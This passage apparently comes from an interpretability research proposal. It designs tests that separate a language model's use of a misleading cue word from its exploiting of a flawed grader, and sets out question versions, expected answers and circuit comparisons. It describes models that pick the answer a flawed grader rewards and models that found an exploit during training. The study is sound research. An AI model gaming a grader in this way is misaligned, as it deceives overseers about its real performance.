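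- When the grader is accurate, the right option usually contains "typically".
- When the record reveals a flaw in the grader, the answer that fits the flaw earns the reward.

The tests would then use three versions of each question:

| Version | Where "typically" appears | Grader | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In the question | Accurate | B, carbon dioxide |
| Cue | In the option "oxygen" | Accurate | A, oxygen |
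| Flawed grader | In the question | Accepts the last option in alphabetical order | A, oxygen |

The baseline can serve as the corrupted prompt for the other two, and the logit difference between A and B can serve as the score throughout. The model has to infer the grader's flaw from the marking record, so it can't just follow an instruction about which answer to give. The researchers would first check that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains neither the misleading word nor a flawed grader.

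They would then extract several circuits for each version with the same method and at matched sizes. If the two processes differ in structure, the results should look different from those of a single mechanism that reads two kinds of cue:

| Test | If the structures differ | If one mechanism reads both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on the other version's prompts | At least one circuit works poorly | Both work well once the parts that read the word or the record are included |
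| Compare the depth and size of the circuits | The versions differ more than repeated extractions do | They differ no more than repeated extractions |
| Read the model's signal for which option is right | It still favours carbon dioxide when the grader is flawed, even though the model answers oxygen | It favours oxygen in both versions |
| Use a flaw that wasn't in the training data | The model adapts its answer to the new flaw | It ignores the flaw or repeats a familiar response |

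The signal for the right option also needs a causal check. If the model uses a separate prediction of the grader, changing the marking record's effect on "accepted" while keeping the signal for "right" fixed should change the answer. Switching to a grader that accepts only two-word options should bring the answer back to carbon dioxide, but a memorised rule for that grader could produce the same result.

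The result could also be one-sided. Suppose the flawed-grader circuit reproduces 80% of the behaviour on the cue prompts, while the cue circuit reproduces only 25% on the flawed-grader prompts. Evaluator modelling would then seem to reuse the shortcut's components and add others, much as BERT's better solution reused its word-matching heads. The two circuits need to be the same size for this comparison because larger circuits tend to work on more tasks. Removing the main components in groups as well as individually would help reveal any that compensate for one another.

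This model would have been deliberately taught both behaviours, so its circuits might not resemble those of a model that discovered an exploit by itself. Researchers could extend the test to Wu and Tang's models, which found an exploit during training. They could measure a logit difference at the token where one of the models' early checks and a later success message diverge, then use it to look for a circuit behind the exploit.
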